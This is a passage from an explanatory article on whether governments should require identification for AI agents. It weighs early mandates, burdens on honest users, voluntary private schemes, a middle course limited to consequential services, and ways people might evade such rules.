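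A mandate could also come too early, because legislators would have to choose a format while NIST is still working out what an agent's identity should contain. A legal deadline can arrive before the technology is ready, as with the EU's digital identity wallets for people. Just over a month before their launch date, shops and banks had no officially certified wallet to accept, and the wallets' features were set to vary between countries.

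A criminal running a downloaded model would ignore a law requiring agent IDs, while honest people who run their own agents might struggle to comply. Chan and colleagues warn that these honest users could lose access to services or have to go through a large deployer. They suggest a free, automatic service to issue IDs, like Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates easy to get. They also worry that companies would use the information in IDs to rank users and unfairly turn some away.

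Voluntary adoption lets each business ask only for what it needs and change its requirements as the technology improves. But private rules can be as hard to escape as a law. If the main payment networks reject an agent, its owner may have no court or regulator to appeal to. A small deployer might also have to satisfy a dozen schemes.

Chan and colleagues propose a middle course in which governments would require identification only for especially consequential services, such as large financial transactions, and would place the duty on the service. This seems more practical than a general mandate because regulators already supervise banks and know where to find them, whereas anyone with a computer can deploy an agent. Unidentified agents could still read websites and make small purchases.

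People would try to get around the rule. Someone could split one large payment into many small ones, so the bank would have to track totals as well as single transactions. Chan and colleagues also expect some people to lend their IDs, or to buy things for others as some adults buy alcohol for minors. They think lenders might hesitate because a borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. The law could deter lenders more strongly by making them liable for what the borrower does.
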